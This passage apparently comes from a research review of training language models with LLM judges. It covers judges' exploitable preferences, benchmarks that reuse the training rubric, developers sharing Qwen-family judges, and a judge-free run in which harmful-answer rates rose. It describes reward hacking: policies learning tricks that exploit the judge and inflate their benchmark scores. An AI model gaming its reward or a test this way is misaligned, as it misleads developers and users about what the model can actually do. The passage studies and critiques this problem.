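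To address habits it had noticed, the team kept the program's score in the reward, told the judge to require exact matches for predictable content, and removed the policy's reasoning before judging. The claim that similar habits inflate the scores of leading closed models is an inference, because outsiders don't have the answers and rewards from those training runs.

#### Benchmarks that share the judge's preferences

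A separate test helps less if it rewards the same things as training. Liu and colleagues showed this on a small scale. When they regraded their medical test with a different model, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini lost much of its apparent gain.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* uses the same five-part rubric in training and in the benchmark it introduces. The Qwen team took the benchmark's tasks from different sources than the training data, so the model can't have memorised the answers, but it could still have learned what the rubric rewards. This may inflate its benchmark score, though that is an inference, and the size of any effect is unknown. Gains on outside tests graded by programs, such as SWE-bench Verified, would not have this weakness.

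#### Errors common to several models

Developers also share judges. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes training the model Qwen3-235B as a judge on human and synthetic preference data. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses a judge built from the same model and the same three sources of data. Olmo 3 and Agent-R², which came from different organisations, also used judges from the Qwen family.

The claim that these models have mistakes in common because of their judges is an inference. It is plausible because a criterion that a judge regularly misreads would push every policy in the same direction. But Wang and colleagues' experiments suggest that policies with different habits could learn different tricks from the same judge. A direct test would train several different models against each of two judges and see whether their new mistakes depend more on the judge or on the original model. If they depend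 more on the judge, agreement between models trained with the same judge would be weak evidence that an answer is right.

#### Training without judges

Developers can't solve these problems simply by leaving judges out. During Mellum2's program-graded training, the version that answers directly improved from 29.9% to 41.7% on competition maths and from 43.1% to 66.3% on a test of tool use. But its rate of harmful answers on HarmBench, a safety test, rose from 8.4% to 23.1%, and it became worse at identifying false premises in questions. The training data had no separate safety category, so the programs' rewards did little to preserve the model's earlier caution. The evidence of this decline came from a judge, GPT-5.2.
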